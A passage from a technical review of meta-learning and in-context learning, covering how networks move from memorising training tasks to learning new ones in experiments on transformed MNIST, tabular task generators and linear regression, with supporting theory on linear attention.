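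Sohn and colleagues left meta-trained agents out of their experiments on the video game StarCraft II for a different reason. They explain that because the dependencies are the same in every task, such agents memorise them and learn no useful way to adapt. More practice time would not correct this, because the agent does not need to discover the dependencies to do well in the training tasks.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021) got a much better result from recurrent agents like those of RL². In one of their two games, two players each choose one of five levers and receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same one. No player may reuse a lever until it has used all five, and each partner repeats its own fixed order of levers. In the other game, one player sees which of five landmarks holds a reward and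 sends a signal to the other, who chooses a landmark. Each partner has its own fixed code for the signals.

Charakorn and colleagues used 60 of the 120 possible partners in each game for training and the other 60 for testing. Over 50 steps, the best agents averaged about 35 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 10 for random choice. When the same type of agent, trained on 50 steps, played for 500, its performance stayed stable.

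A longer lifetime is much easier to handle in these games than in the maze. Every choice can bring an immediate reward and provides information about the partner, so the agent does not have to give up a series of rewards to learn. Charakorn and colleagues call this an easy setup. Once the agent knows the partner's order or code, the best behaviour is to keep using it, whether 10 steps remain or 400, but in the maze the remaining time determines which reward to pursue. The result shows only that the agents could retain what they had learned, whereas Sohn and colleagues' tasks required agents to keep learning from additional practice.

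The cooperative agents had more trouble when the partner changed partway through an episode. They still adapted, but in the signalling game they adapted more slowly to later partners than to the first. Charakorn and colleagues think the agents had learned to treat the blank hidden state at the start of an episode as a sign of a new partner, and this cue was missing after a switch. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) describes the general problem that, when an environment changes, a longer history contains more evidence but also more outdated information.

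### Recent agents beyond their trained lifetime

A longer lifetime also gives an agent a longer history to handle, and a network may handle it badly if it is longer than any history in training. One way to reduce that risk is to limit how long any part of the memory runs. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) restart a detailed memory at the beginning of each episode and carry forward only a short summary of each earlier one. They trained on five episodes per task and tested on 25. In a task where a simulated runner has to work out its target speed, returns stayed stable in the later episodes. But returns were already strong in the first episode, so the agent had little left to learn, and they did not compare it with an agent trained on 25 episodes. Interpreting such a result depends heavily on knowing when an agent's memory resets and whether it persists across episodes, and *In-Context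 Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* recommends that researchers report both.

Some language-model agents also benefit from more time than they had in training. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), agents trained with up to 50 turns per task and had 100 in testing, and the gains came mainly on the hardest tasks and in applications absent from training. Training that rewards only answers finished within a limit can prevent this benefit. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) explains that it encourages a model to stop near that limit even when it has more room. *IterResearch* (2025) attributes its agent's ability to run far beyond its training length partly to a working state that stays the same size however long the run. This should help only as long as the states the agent meets late in a run resemble those in training.

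## Transformed image datasets: from memorising tasks to learning new ones

Lange and Sprekeler's grid world had only 55 possible mazes, so an agent could do well by recognising each one. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, trained networks on very different numbers of image classification tasks to find out when the networks begin to learn tasks that are new to them. The network receives the correct label after every prediction, whatever it predicted, so, like the coin predictor, it gives up nothing to get this evidence.

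### Making many tasks out of one dataset

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, each with a label from 0 to 9. By itself it is a single task. Kirsch and colleagues turned it into many by transforming both the images and the labels. They treated each image as a list of $N_x$ pixel values and multiplied it by a random matrix $A$, so that every new value is a random weighted sum of all the old ones. To a person, the result looks like noise. They also drew a random permutation $\rho$ of the ten labels, so that all the 3s might get the label 7 and all the 7s the label 0. Each pair of transformations defines one task:

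$$D^{(k)} = \left\{\left(A^{(k)}\bar{x}_i,\; \rho^{(k)}(\bar{y}_i)\right)\right\}, \qquad A^{(k)}_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1/N_x)$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{y}_i$ are an original image and its label, and $k$ numbers the tasks.

The transformed images still contain what a learner needs. Multiplying by $A$ roughly preserves the distance between any two images, because the entries of $A$ have variance $1/N_x$. Two similar 3s remain similar, so a rule such as "copy the label of the most similar earlier image" works in every task. The transformation loses the original arrangement of the pixels, but Kirsch and colleagues don't consider that arrangement essential, since ordinary fully connected networks do equally well on images after a random rotation of this sort.

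The label permutation forces the network to use the examples, because an image alone doesn't reveal which label its class has received in a new task. If all permutations are equally likely, no predictor can label the first image correctly in more than 10% of tasks.

For each training sequence, the experimenters picked a task from a fixed pool and drew 100 of its examples in random order. A transformer processed them one at a time. At each position, it received the current image and the correct label of the previous image, and it output a probability for each of the ten labels. The outer loop reduced the same loss as in the coin experiment, summed over the whole sequence. During testing, the weights stayed fixed, and the network received images it had not seen in training, under either old or new transformations.

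### Why a network without examples needs more weights for every task

Kirsch and colleagues first tried a simple feed-forward network that received one image at a time and no labelled examples. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size. Without labelled examples, the network has to identify from the image which transformation produced it and then retrieve the label permutation from its weights, so each additional task gives it more to store. This matches an earlier finding that networks of many designs store a roughly constant amount of information per weight.

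The transformer can instead infer the permutation from the labelled examples. A procedure for this takes the same space in the weights however many tasks there are. Once the network and the number of tasks were large enough, the transformer could fit a seemingly unlimited number of tasks. It also did well on new transformations of MNIST, which the feed-forward network never did at any size.

### The three phases

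To see how the transformer was solving its tasks, Kirsch and colleagues measured how much its accuracy improved from the first image of a sequence to the last. They did this for training tasks, for new transformations of the same images, and for transformations of Fashion MNIST, a different dataset of clothing images.

With few training tasks, accuracy on them did not rise within a sequence, because the network had memorised them and could answer correctly from the start. With more tasks, accuracy rose within a sequence on the training tasks but not on new ones, so the network was using the examples to identify which training task they came from. With still more tasks, accuracy also rose on new transformations and on Fashion MNIST. Kirsch and colleagues report that this general learning required at least $2^{13}$, or 8,192, training tasks.

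The new tasks also test how a network responds to altered feedback, because the same classes have different labels in them. A network that ignored the labels could not improve on these tasks.

The transition does not always happen at 8,192 tasks. In a separate set of runs, networks trained on 16,384 tasks still memorised them, while networks trained on 65,536 learned to generalise. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not make the memorising networks generalise later in training. The transition can also be gradual. On MNIST, the loss on new tasks dropped sharply at a certain number of training tasks, but on Fashion MNIST it fell much more smoothly.

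Near the MNIST transition, identical settings could lead to either solution, as they did in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer with 32 random seeds at each of several task counts. Almost every run ended in either a cluster of memorising solutions or a cluster of generalising ones. From about 6,000 tasks, some runs found the generalising solution, which had a lower training loss, and at higher counts all runs found it.

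Among the memorising networks, the training loss rose with the number of tasks, which Kirsch and colleagues attribute to limited capacity. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied a small transformer on an artificial task in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They concluded that the outcome depends on how quickly the parts of the network that memorise learn, compared with the parts that generalise, and they argue against explaining the whole transition by limited capacity. On their account, the two clusters appear because these parts learn at similar speeds near the threshold.

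Only the larger networks generalised in the image experiments. This also fits poorly with an explanation based on capacity alone, which predicts that small networks should switch to general learning first, although the smaller networks may have had too little room for a learning procedure. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same switch consistently across many other settings, including linear regression and predicting draws from an urn.

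### How well the learned algorithm works

Kirsch and colleagues gave their transformer and other learners 99 labelled examples each, then tested them on the 100th. All the meta-learned methods had trained only on transformations of MNIST. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) started from scratch on each task and updated its weights after each example. MAML did the same from starting weights chosen by meta-training. The LSTM, like the transformer, learned by updating only its activations. VSML was an earlier recurrent design whose built-in symmetries make it treat all inputs and all labels alike.

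| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | KMNIST | Random | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 100% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 99.8% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 58.7% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 100% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 100% | 24.1% | 17.5% |

KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Each "Random" task consists of ten random images with random labels, which recur throughout the sequence.

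The transformer's figures average three training runs, with 16 tasks per dataset and 16 sequences per task. Each figure is based on 768 predictions, so chance alone could shift it by about three percentage points. The transformer's lead over SGD on MNIST is therefore uncertain, but its leads on Fashion MNIST and KMNIST are too large for chance to explain easily. SGD is also a fairly weak baseline here, because it used each example only once, and the version that did best on MNIST had no hidden layers. The results show that the transformer learned a procedure that makes good use of 99 examples, including examples of clothes and Japanese characters, but not that it beats the best methods a person could design for so few examples. VSML did better than the transformer on every dataset except the random one, where both were perfect, so VSML's built-in symmetries still had some value.

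### Memory matters more than the number of weights

The LSTM trained on the same kind of tasks as the transformer but still did badly. Its result on the random images suggests that it had trouble remembering labels. The 99 examples contain only ten different images, so each image has usually appeared about ten times before the test, and a learner just has to remember its label. The LSTM did this 59% of the time.

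A network must store everything it learns within a task in its state, the numbers it carries forward from earlier examples. The LSTM had a hidden state of 256 numbers. A transformer keeps separate records, called keys and values, for every earlier example in every layer. With Kirsch and colleagues' default settings (four layers, each with eight sets of 32-number keys and values), that comes to about 2,000 numbers per example, or about 200,000 by the end of a sequence.

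To test whether the size of the state was the cause, they varied it in several architectures, including the transformer, the LSTM, a version of VSML without the symmetries, and a modified LSTM that stores a matrix instead of a vector. Architectures with equally large states learned about equally well, even when their numbers of weights were very different. State size therefore predicted performance better than the number of weights did. In an ordinary LSTM, doubling the hidden state quadruples the weights that connect it to itself, so adding memory requires many more weights. A matrix memory can be enlarged with far fewer.

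Some of the LSTM's weakness may come from training rather than memory, since Kirsch and colleagues found that larger hidden states were harder to optimise. But the agreement between such different designs is good evidence that state size matters. State size also explains why an LSTM with 48 hidden units was enough for Lange and Sprekeler's bandit. That agent had to track one uncertain arm, whereas a classifier has to store what ten unfamiliar classes look like and which label belongs to each. A network with too little memory may therefore fail to become a learner even when its training tasks are diverse enough to require learning.

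### Long plateaus in meta-training

A larger pool of tasks makes memorisation less useful, but it can also delay learning. In one run with 65,536 tasks made from Fashion MNIST, the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 training steps and then fell sharply. Someone who stopped this run at 30,000 steps would have concluded that the network could not learn the tasks.

During such a plateau, Kirsch and colleagues saw the loss on the training tasks fall very slightly while the loss on new tasks rose, because the network was memorising small biases in its training data. They suspect that this early memorisation helps general learning begin, and that a larger pool of tasks prolongs the plateau because it makes memorising harder.

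They then varied the number of tasks and the batch size (the number of tasks used for each weight update), and stopped all runs after 50,000 steps. By then, some networks had memorised, some had learned to generalise, and some were still on the plateau. General learning required a large enough batch and a pool of tasks neither too small nor too large for the training time. The stuck networks might still have learned with more steps, so the upper limit on the number of tasks depends on the length of meta-training.

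With larger batches, the networks left the plateau in fewer steps, probably because averaging over more tasks makes each weight update less noisy. But they trained on more tasks in total before leaving it, so larger batches mainly help those who can process many tasks in parallel.

Another remedy is to reduce a constant in the optimiser, Adam. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Most gradients on the plateau were so small that this constant kept Adam from scaling them up properly. Reducing it shortened the plateau by more than half.

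The most effective remedy was to make some of the training data easier. Kirsch and colleagues used one fixed label permutation instead of a random one in part of each batch, which removed the plateau completely. The network first memorised the fixed permutation and then became a general learner, even when most of the data used that permutation. In the runs that tested how accuracy improves with examples, they used it for 90% of the tasks, which came from a pool of $2^{25}$ (about 34 million). They don't know exactly why the transition happens, but the result shows that a bias towards one easily memorised answer need not prevent a network from learning more generally.

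Mixing different kinds of task can also shorten a plateau. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to infer mathematical functions from examples. In linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of ten inputs, and the network has to infer the weights. In a sparse parity task, each of the ten inputs is 1 or −1, the output is the product of two or three of them, and the network has to identify which ones. The table gives the average number of training steps before the network left the plateau for three of the six kinds of task in the experiment.

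| Kinds of task trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Sparse parity, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

The total batch size was the same throughout, so with six kinds of task the network saw only a sixth as many linear regression examples per step. It still learned linear regression almost 20 times sooner.

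This seems to contradict the image experiments, in which more tasks meant a longer plateau. But *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that researchers use "task diversity" to mean either the number of tasks of one kind or the number of different kinds. Kirsch and colleagues increased the number of tasks of one kind, while Kim and colleagues increased the number of kinds.

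Kim and colleagues think that all their tasks share some structure that is hard to learn, and that seeing it in several forms makes it easier. To test this, they trained a network on one kind of task until it left the plateau and then switched it to another kind. It left the second plateau sooner than a new network would have. They could not identify the shared structure. Training first on finding an earlier copy of an item and repeating what followed it did not help much, so the structure is not just that skill. Mixing tasks also did not help with every task. One task, built from randomly generated formal languages, sped up learning of the others but was not learned any sooner itself.

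They also found that, on the plateau, the network uses the examples to recognise the kind of task and then gives the answer that is best on average for that kind. It does not use them to find the particular function. So partway through meta-training, a network that will later become a learner can behave as if it had one hard-coded heuristic for each kind of task.

### How general the algorithm is

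All the methods did poorly on photographs. The transformer got 19.4% on CIFAR10 and 14.6% on SVHN, where guessing among ten labels would give 10%. SGD did no better, so the low scores partly reflect how hard it is to learn to classify photographs from the raw pixels of 99 images. Random projection makes this harder because it removes the arrangement of the pixels, which image-recognition networks normally use, so no procedure learned from such tasks could use that arrangement.

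To check whether the images or the learning procedure was the problem, Kirsch and colleagues passed the images through a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then applied the random projections to that network's output. After meta-training on MNIST processed this way, the transformer reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR10 with 100 examples. The procedure it learned from digits therefore also works on photographs if something else supplies useful features. But those features came from ordinary training on over a million photographs, so the result is better evidence of the procedure's flexibility than of its power.

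A more basic limit is that all the training tasks are built the same way. The pool of 34 million tasks uses the same ten digits, with the pixels mixed and the labels shuffled. Every task has the same number of classes, and because the projections roughly preserve distances, the classes overlap in much the same way. A procedure that suits this geometry can succeed on all of them. Fashion MNIST and KMNIST are real tests of transfer, but like MNIST, they have ten classes of small, centred, greyscale images. The network also accepts only one size of input and output, and it trained on sequences of 100 examples, whereas ordinary learning algorithms can process millions. It is fair to call the procedure "general-purpose" if that means it works on unfamiliar datasets of this type, but the experiments do not show that it works much beyond them.

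### More varied sources of tasks

Kirsch and colleagues called better ways of generating tasks an important next step. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) got variety from real datasets instead of random transformations. They drew tasks from Meta-Album, a collection of 30 image datasets in ten domains such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. Each task had five classes, with five labelled images per class. They trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth. Increasing the number of training datasets from 9 to 18 and then 27 improved accuracy in every domain, though only modestly in microscopy, manufacturing and text recognition.

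To test whether the extra classes or the extra images were responsible, they trained on three versions of the collection. The smallest had 20 classes per dataset. The middle version had up to several hundred, with the same number of images per class, and the largest had the same classes as the middle one but about five times as many images. On photographs of birds from outside the collection, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 88.9% with more classes, and then only to 90.4% with more images. On tasks drawn from CIFAR images, it rose from 60.5% to 79.0% with more classes, and then fell to 76.3% with more images.

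More classes also meant more images overall, so the first increase alone doesn't show which of the two caused it. The small effect of adding images later is stronger evidence that variety of classes matters most. These scores aren't comparable with the 19.4% above, because there were only five classes to choose from and the features came from a network trained on ImageNet. Generality was still limited, as the middle version reached only 31.4% on images of skin lesions, where guessing would give 20%.

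Researchers who work on tables of data have studied task generators more systematically. Their networks read labelled rows of a table and predict the missing labels of other rows, much as the transformer predicts the label of the 100th image. These networks often train entirely on artificial tables. *Mitra* (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) compared six generators. One draws a random network of causes and effects among the columns. The other five use different forms of decision tree, which assign labels through a series of yes-or-no questions.

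Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network on each of six generators and tested each network on tables from all six and on real tables. They then combined generators and rated the results on real data with Elo scores, which are relative. The causal generator alone scored 1,000. Adding a tree generator whose tables the causally trained network predicted badly raised the score to 1,063, and adding a third generator raised it to 1,076. With all six, the score was 1,062. One of the extra generators performed well by itself but added little to the mixture because the other networks could already predict its tables. Another produced tables that were hard for all the networks to predict, but training on it alone gave the worst results on real data. More generators therefore help only when they add something both new and relevant to the final use.

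Studies from 2026 support and refine this. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), on finding unusual rows in tables, reports that networks trained on tables from one generator did well on that generator's tables but less well on tables from others. It therefore uses a mixture of generators and adjusts the choice of training data as the network improves. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) describes a generator that discards any table on which a standard tree method cannot reliably beat a constant prediction. Such tables would add variety, but the best response to them is a constant prediction.

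*TAFFY* (2026) puts some of the variety inside each task by combining rows from several related sources in one training context, without labelling their sources, so that the network can compare how the data vary under different conditions. In their image experiments, Braccaioli and colleagues found no clear advantage from mixing classes from different datasets within a task. Mixing may help more when the sources are related, as they are in *TAFFY*.

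*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) uses the broadest data generator so far. It trains networks to predict the output of random programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. In principle, these programs can produce any pattern that a computer can. The results suggest that this data can teach networks widely applicable prediction strategies.

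Even so broad a generator doesn't guarantee good performance on every task. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied a predictor whose average training loss is within $\eta$ bits of the Bayes-optimal predictor's. For a task that makes up a fraction $w$ of the training distribution, they proved that the total squared prediction error $S$ satisfies

$$S \le \frac{e \ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

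If $\eta$ is 0.1, the limit is about 4.7 for a task that makes up a tenth of training and about 121 for one that makes up a thousandth. A predictor can make many mistakes on a rare task while barely affecting its average loss. Li and Teng showed that the $\eta/w$ term is unavoidable in the worst case, although the extra error averaged over the training distribution is only on the order of $\eta$.

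They also considered the case where tasks occur more or less often in testing than in training. If no task becomes more than $C$ times as common in testing, the error is at most on the order of $\log C + C\eta$. This suggests that fixing the label permutation in 90% of training tasks carries limited risk. The other 10% still have random permutations, so $C$ is only 10 when all permutations are equally common in testing.

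The theorem gives no such assurance for tasks that the generator never produces. A network trained on transformed digits did well on one such task, Fashion MNIST, but not on another, CIFAR10. Li and Teng see their result as a reason to add artificial examples of important kinds of task that are rare in training.

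## Linear regression with a limited pool of tasks

Kirsch and colleagues could not compare their networks with an optimum, because nobody can calculate the best possible predictions for the transformed digits in the image experiments. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression, where a formula gives the best prediction. Each task is a list of eight weights, $w$. Each input $x$ is a list of eight random numbers, and its target $y$ is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. A transformer reads up to 16 input-target pairs from one task and predicts each target from its input and the pairs before it.

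Raventós and colleagues drew a pool of $M$ weight vectors, with every weight taken from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Meta-training used only the vectors in this pool, but every sequence had new inputs and noise. They tested the transformer on new vectors from the same normal distribution. Task diversity here is the size of the pool.

### Two ideal predictors

As in Ortega and colleagues' coin experiment, the best prediction averages over the possible tasks, weighted by how likely each one is given the examples. If the task must come from the pool, the best estimate of its weights is

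$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2$$

where $E_i$ is the total squared error that pool vector $w^{(i)}$ makes on the examples so far. Vectors that fit badly soon count for almost nothing. This is the memorising predictor, and what it does is task identification.

If the task can be any vector from the normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

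$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ is the list of their targets and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits the examples by least squares while pulling the estimated weights slightly towards zero, which matters less as examples accumulate. It is the generalising predictor, because its formula contains no stored tasks and so works for any $w$.

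An invented example with a single weight shows how differently the two behave. The pool contains only +1 and −1, and the new task has a weight of 0.5. Every input is 1 or −1, and the noise variance is again 0.25. After $n$ examples, all the evidence about the weight is in the sum $s = \sum_j x_j y_j$, and the formulas reduce to

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \tanh(4s), \qquad \hat w_{\text{gen}} = \frac{s}{n + 0.25}$$

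Tanh rises steeply through zero and flattens out at 1 and −1. If the noise cancels out, $s$ is $n/2$ and the estimates are as follows.

| Examples | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The memorising predictor converges on +1, the closest task in its pool, as it sees more examples. Because of noise, the evidence favours −1 about 16% of the time after one example, but only about 2% of the time after four.

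The memorising predictor is more accurate than ridge regression on tasks from the pool. After one example, its estimate has an average squared error of about 0.07, compared with 0.20 for ridge regression. After 16 examples, its error is practically zero, while ridge regression's is still 0.015.

### Where the transformer changes over

The main transformer had eight layers and trained for 500,000 updates on 256 sequences each. With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, its error on those tasks was close to that of the memorising predictor, and it did badly on new ones. With larger pools, its predictions became less like the memorising predictor's and more like those of ridge regression, and it did far better than the memorising predictor on new tasks.

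This change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues needed a way to define the threshold. They kept each pool the same, trained on more sequences per task, and measured how far the transformer's predictions were from those of ridge regression. More training on the same tasks should make the transformer specialise in them, and for pools of roughly a thousand to 16,384 ($2^{14}$) tasks, its predictions moved further from ridge regression. From 32,768 ($2^{15}$) tasks, they moved closer. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of updates.

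Too little training on each task cannot easily explain this. The standard run contained 128 million sequences, so even with a pool of 16,384 tasks, each task appeared about 7,800 times.

Raventós and colleagues also tested the transformer on tasks halfway between two members of the pool. With 32 tasks in the pool, it did no better on these than the memorising predictor. With 1,024 it did better than the memorising predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

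The threshold depends on the network's size. A smaller transformer, with four layers and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each item inside it) half as long as the main one's, had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, but making the main one wider had no effect. These results fit a limited-capacity explanation better than the image experiments did, where only the larger networks generalised. But that explanation fails in its simple form, in which the transformer merely stores blurred copies of the tasks. Such a transformer should behave like a memorising predictor that replaces each stored vector with a small cloud of vectors. Raventós and colleagues built this predictor with the cloud width that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made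 the predictions less accurate.

Tasks with more weights need a larger pool. With a larger transformer, the threshold was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 weights, $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32, or about 2,000 tasks per weight. The memorising predictor gets worse much faster as the number of weights grows, because the pool has to cover a space whose volume grows exponentially. With about a million tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at every number of weights, while the memorising predictor moved further from it as the number grew.

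These runs do not show how noise affects the threshold, because Raventós and colleagues raised the noise variance from 0.25 to 1 as the number of weights increased, to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The one-weight example suggests that noise could lower the threshold. When noise is strong, tanh stays in its steep part and the two predictors give similar answers, so memorising helps less in training.

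### Why the training objective cannot explain the change

In training, every task comes from the pool, so the memorising predictor has the lowest average loss. Ridge regression has a higher loss on any finite pool. A transformer that moves towards ridge regression as training continues is therefore moving away from the best solution to the training problem, and Raventós and colleagues confirm that this results in a higher training loss. Missing the optimum makes the transformer more adaptable here, whereas it left agents unable to adapt in Norman and Clune's bandit tasks.

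The objective explains why the five-loaf robot never tries the wood oven, but not why a transformer trained on a finite pool of tasks learns ridge regression. Something in the network or its training must favour that solution. Raventós and colleagues suspect implicit regularisation, a preference for simpler solutions that isn't written into the loss. The effect of weight decay, which makes such a preference explicit, supports their suspicion.

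They also compared the weights of small transformers trained on finite pools with those of transformers trained on a new task in every sequence. For pools of about 8,000 tasks or more, averaging the two sets of weights produced a network with nearly as low a training loss as the two originals. For smaller pools, the averaged network's loss was much higher. Transformers trained on large pools therefore seem to reach much the same solution as those trained on unlimited tasks.

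These transformers might still memorise the pool if they trained for longer. Small transformers below the threshold approached ridge regression early in training and later moved away from it. Those above the threshold were still approaching it when training ended, and four times as much training did not move the threshold. This makes undertraining a less likely explanation, though no finite run can rule out later memorisation.

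### A theory for linear attention

Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed a simplified version that leaves out the usual normalisation step, called softmax, and the layers that normally follow attention. Apart from one extra term, a single layer of linear attention predicts

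$$\hat y = x_{\text{new}}^\top\, \Gamma \left(\frac{d}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of weights in a task and $\ell$ the number of examples. With the input scaling that Lu and colleagues use, the part in brackets is a rough estimate of the task vector, and it becomes accurate as examples accumulate. So most of the inner loop is already built in, and meta-training only has to choose the matrix $\Gamma$. This has about $d^2$ entries, so the number of training sequences needs to grow in proportion to $d^2$.

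They measured generalisation by the gap $g$ between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. Ridge regression has no gap, because it treats all tasks alike. For very large $d$, the gap depends on $\kappa$, the number of training tasks divided by $d$. If both the context and the training set are also very long relative to $d$ and $d^2$, it becomes

$$g = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \kappa < 1 \\[4pt] 0 & \kappa > 1 \end{cases}$$

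Here $\rho$ is the noise variance and $c$ is a constant that relates the amount of training data to the context length. The transition occurs exactly where the number of tasks equals the number of weights.

Geometry explains where the transition occurs. Fifty task vectors span only half of a 100-dimensional space. Training gives $\Gamma$ no information about the other half, which on average contains half of a new task vector's squared length. This matches the formula, which gives a gap of 0.5 without noise. A hundred random task vectors span the whole space.

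For shorter contexts, the gap shrinks gradually, in proportion to $1/\kappa$, when there are many tasks. The memorising predictor would need a number of tasks exponential in $d$ to achieve the same. With too few tasks, longer contexts can do harm. In the theory without regularisation, if there are fewer tasks than weights and enough training data, the error on new tasks grows without limit as examples are added to the context.

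Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the theory to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others, and to test tasks that vary in different directions from the training tasks. One part of the test error depends on how well the training and test directions match. More training tasks steadily reduce the test error when the match is good, but can increase it when the match is poor, because the network applies what it learned about the training tasks to test tasks that differ from them. The researchers also found cases where training on the test distribution itself is not the best choice.

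Both theories describe a network that has finished training. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the whole course of training for one layer of linear attention. Every training sequence in their model has its own task, so $P$ is the number of both tasks and sequences. The learned weights, written as a list $\theta$, follow

$$\theta(t) = e^{-At}\theta(0) + A^{-1}\left(I - e^{-At}\right)b$$

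where the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ come from the training data. Each independent direction in the space of weights learns at its own rate, which is an eigenvalue of $A$. With $d$ inputs there are $d(d+1)$ weights to learn. If $P$ is smaller than this and there is no weight decay, some eigenvalues are zero and the corresponding directions never change.

With small $P$, the test error rises during training because the network fits chance features of its few tasks. With larger $P$ the error falls, and the $P$ needed for this grows with the number of inputs. Context length matters because a short context gives a noisy sample of the inputs. When the context has as many examples as there are inputs, about half of the variation in the evidence that reaches the weights is due to chance. With ten times as many examples, about a tenth is. In this model, the effect of more tasks cannot be separated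 from that of more data, because every added sequence adds both. The model's requirement of roughly $d^2$ tasks is therefore compatible with Lu and colleagues' threshold of $d$, since their theory also needs about $d^2$ sequences.

### Covering more of the space of tasks

A pool can contain many tasks that are all nearly the same. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, therefore varied how different the training tasks were. Each task is a vector of ten weights with length 1, so it is a point on the unit sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks come from a cap around one point on the sphere. A cap that extends 90° from its centre is a hemisphere, and one that extends 180° is the whole sphere. In the main experiment, every sequence used a new vector from the cap, so the number of tasks was not a limit.

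Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on caps of about 120° or more did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the centre of the cap. A noise variance of 0.25 raised this threshold to about 135°.

The Bayes-optimal predictor for a cap can't do this, because it rules out every vector outside the cap. For a task outside the cap, its best possible estimate is the nearest vector inside. The transformers did better than that, to some extent even from 45°. As with the finite pools, they generalised because they had not reached the optimum for their training tasks.

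In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so the transformer has to generalise only to the remaining 6%, although these are the tasks least like the average training task. In three dimensions, the same cap covers only 75%, yet Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about the same angle. The transition therefore seems to depend on how far the tasks spread rather than on the share of the sphere they cover. The number of layers did not affect the transition either.

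The number of unused directions cannot explain this transition, because even a 15° cap contains vectors that span all ten dimensions. But tasks from such a cap share a strong common direction, which a network can exploit. Specialising in this way is useful as long as the test tasks come from the same cap. On those tasks, transformers trained on narrow caps predicted better than ordinary least squares when given only a few examples.

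To combine the two kinds of diversity, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers on caps of 12 widths with 4 to 2,048 tasks each. They counted a normalised error below 0.01 as good and found three regimes.

| Number of training tasks | Width of the cap | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks far from its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Any | Poor | Poor |
| Enough | Narrow | Good | Poor |
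| Enough | Wide | Good | Good |

The boundaries ran diagonally, so the number of tasks needed depended on the width of the cap. With a wider cap, a transformer needed more tasks to do well even inside the cap, probably because the same number of tasks is spread more thinly.

Transformers in the middle regime improve with experience on tasks that were absent from training, so they pass the test on unseen tasks if those tasks come from the same cap as the training tasks. But tests on tasks from further away show that what they have learned works only over a limited range.

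The transition angle varies between problems and is not always 120°. It was about 135° for a classification problem, and about 60° or 135° for a small non-linear function, depending on how its parameters were drawn. Goddard and colleagues also cite a study by Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) in which transformers failed when the test vectors were at right angles to the training vectors. Linear attention should fail on these tasks too, because they lie entirely in the unused directions.

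### How far linear attention resembles a full transformer

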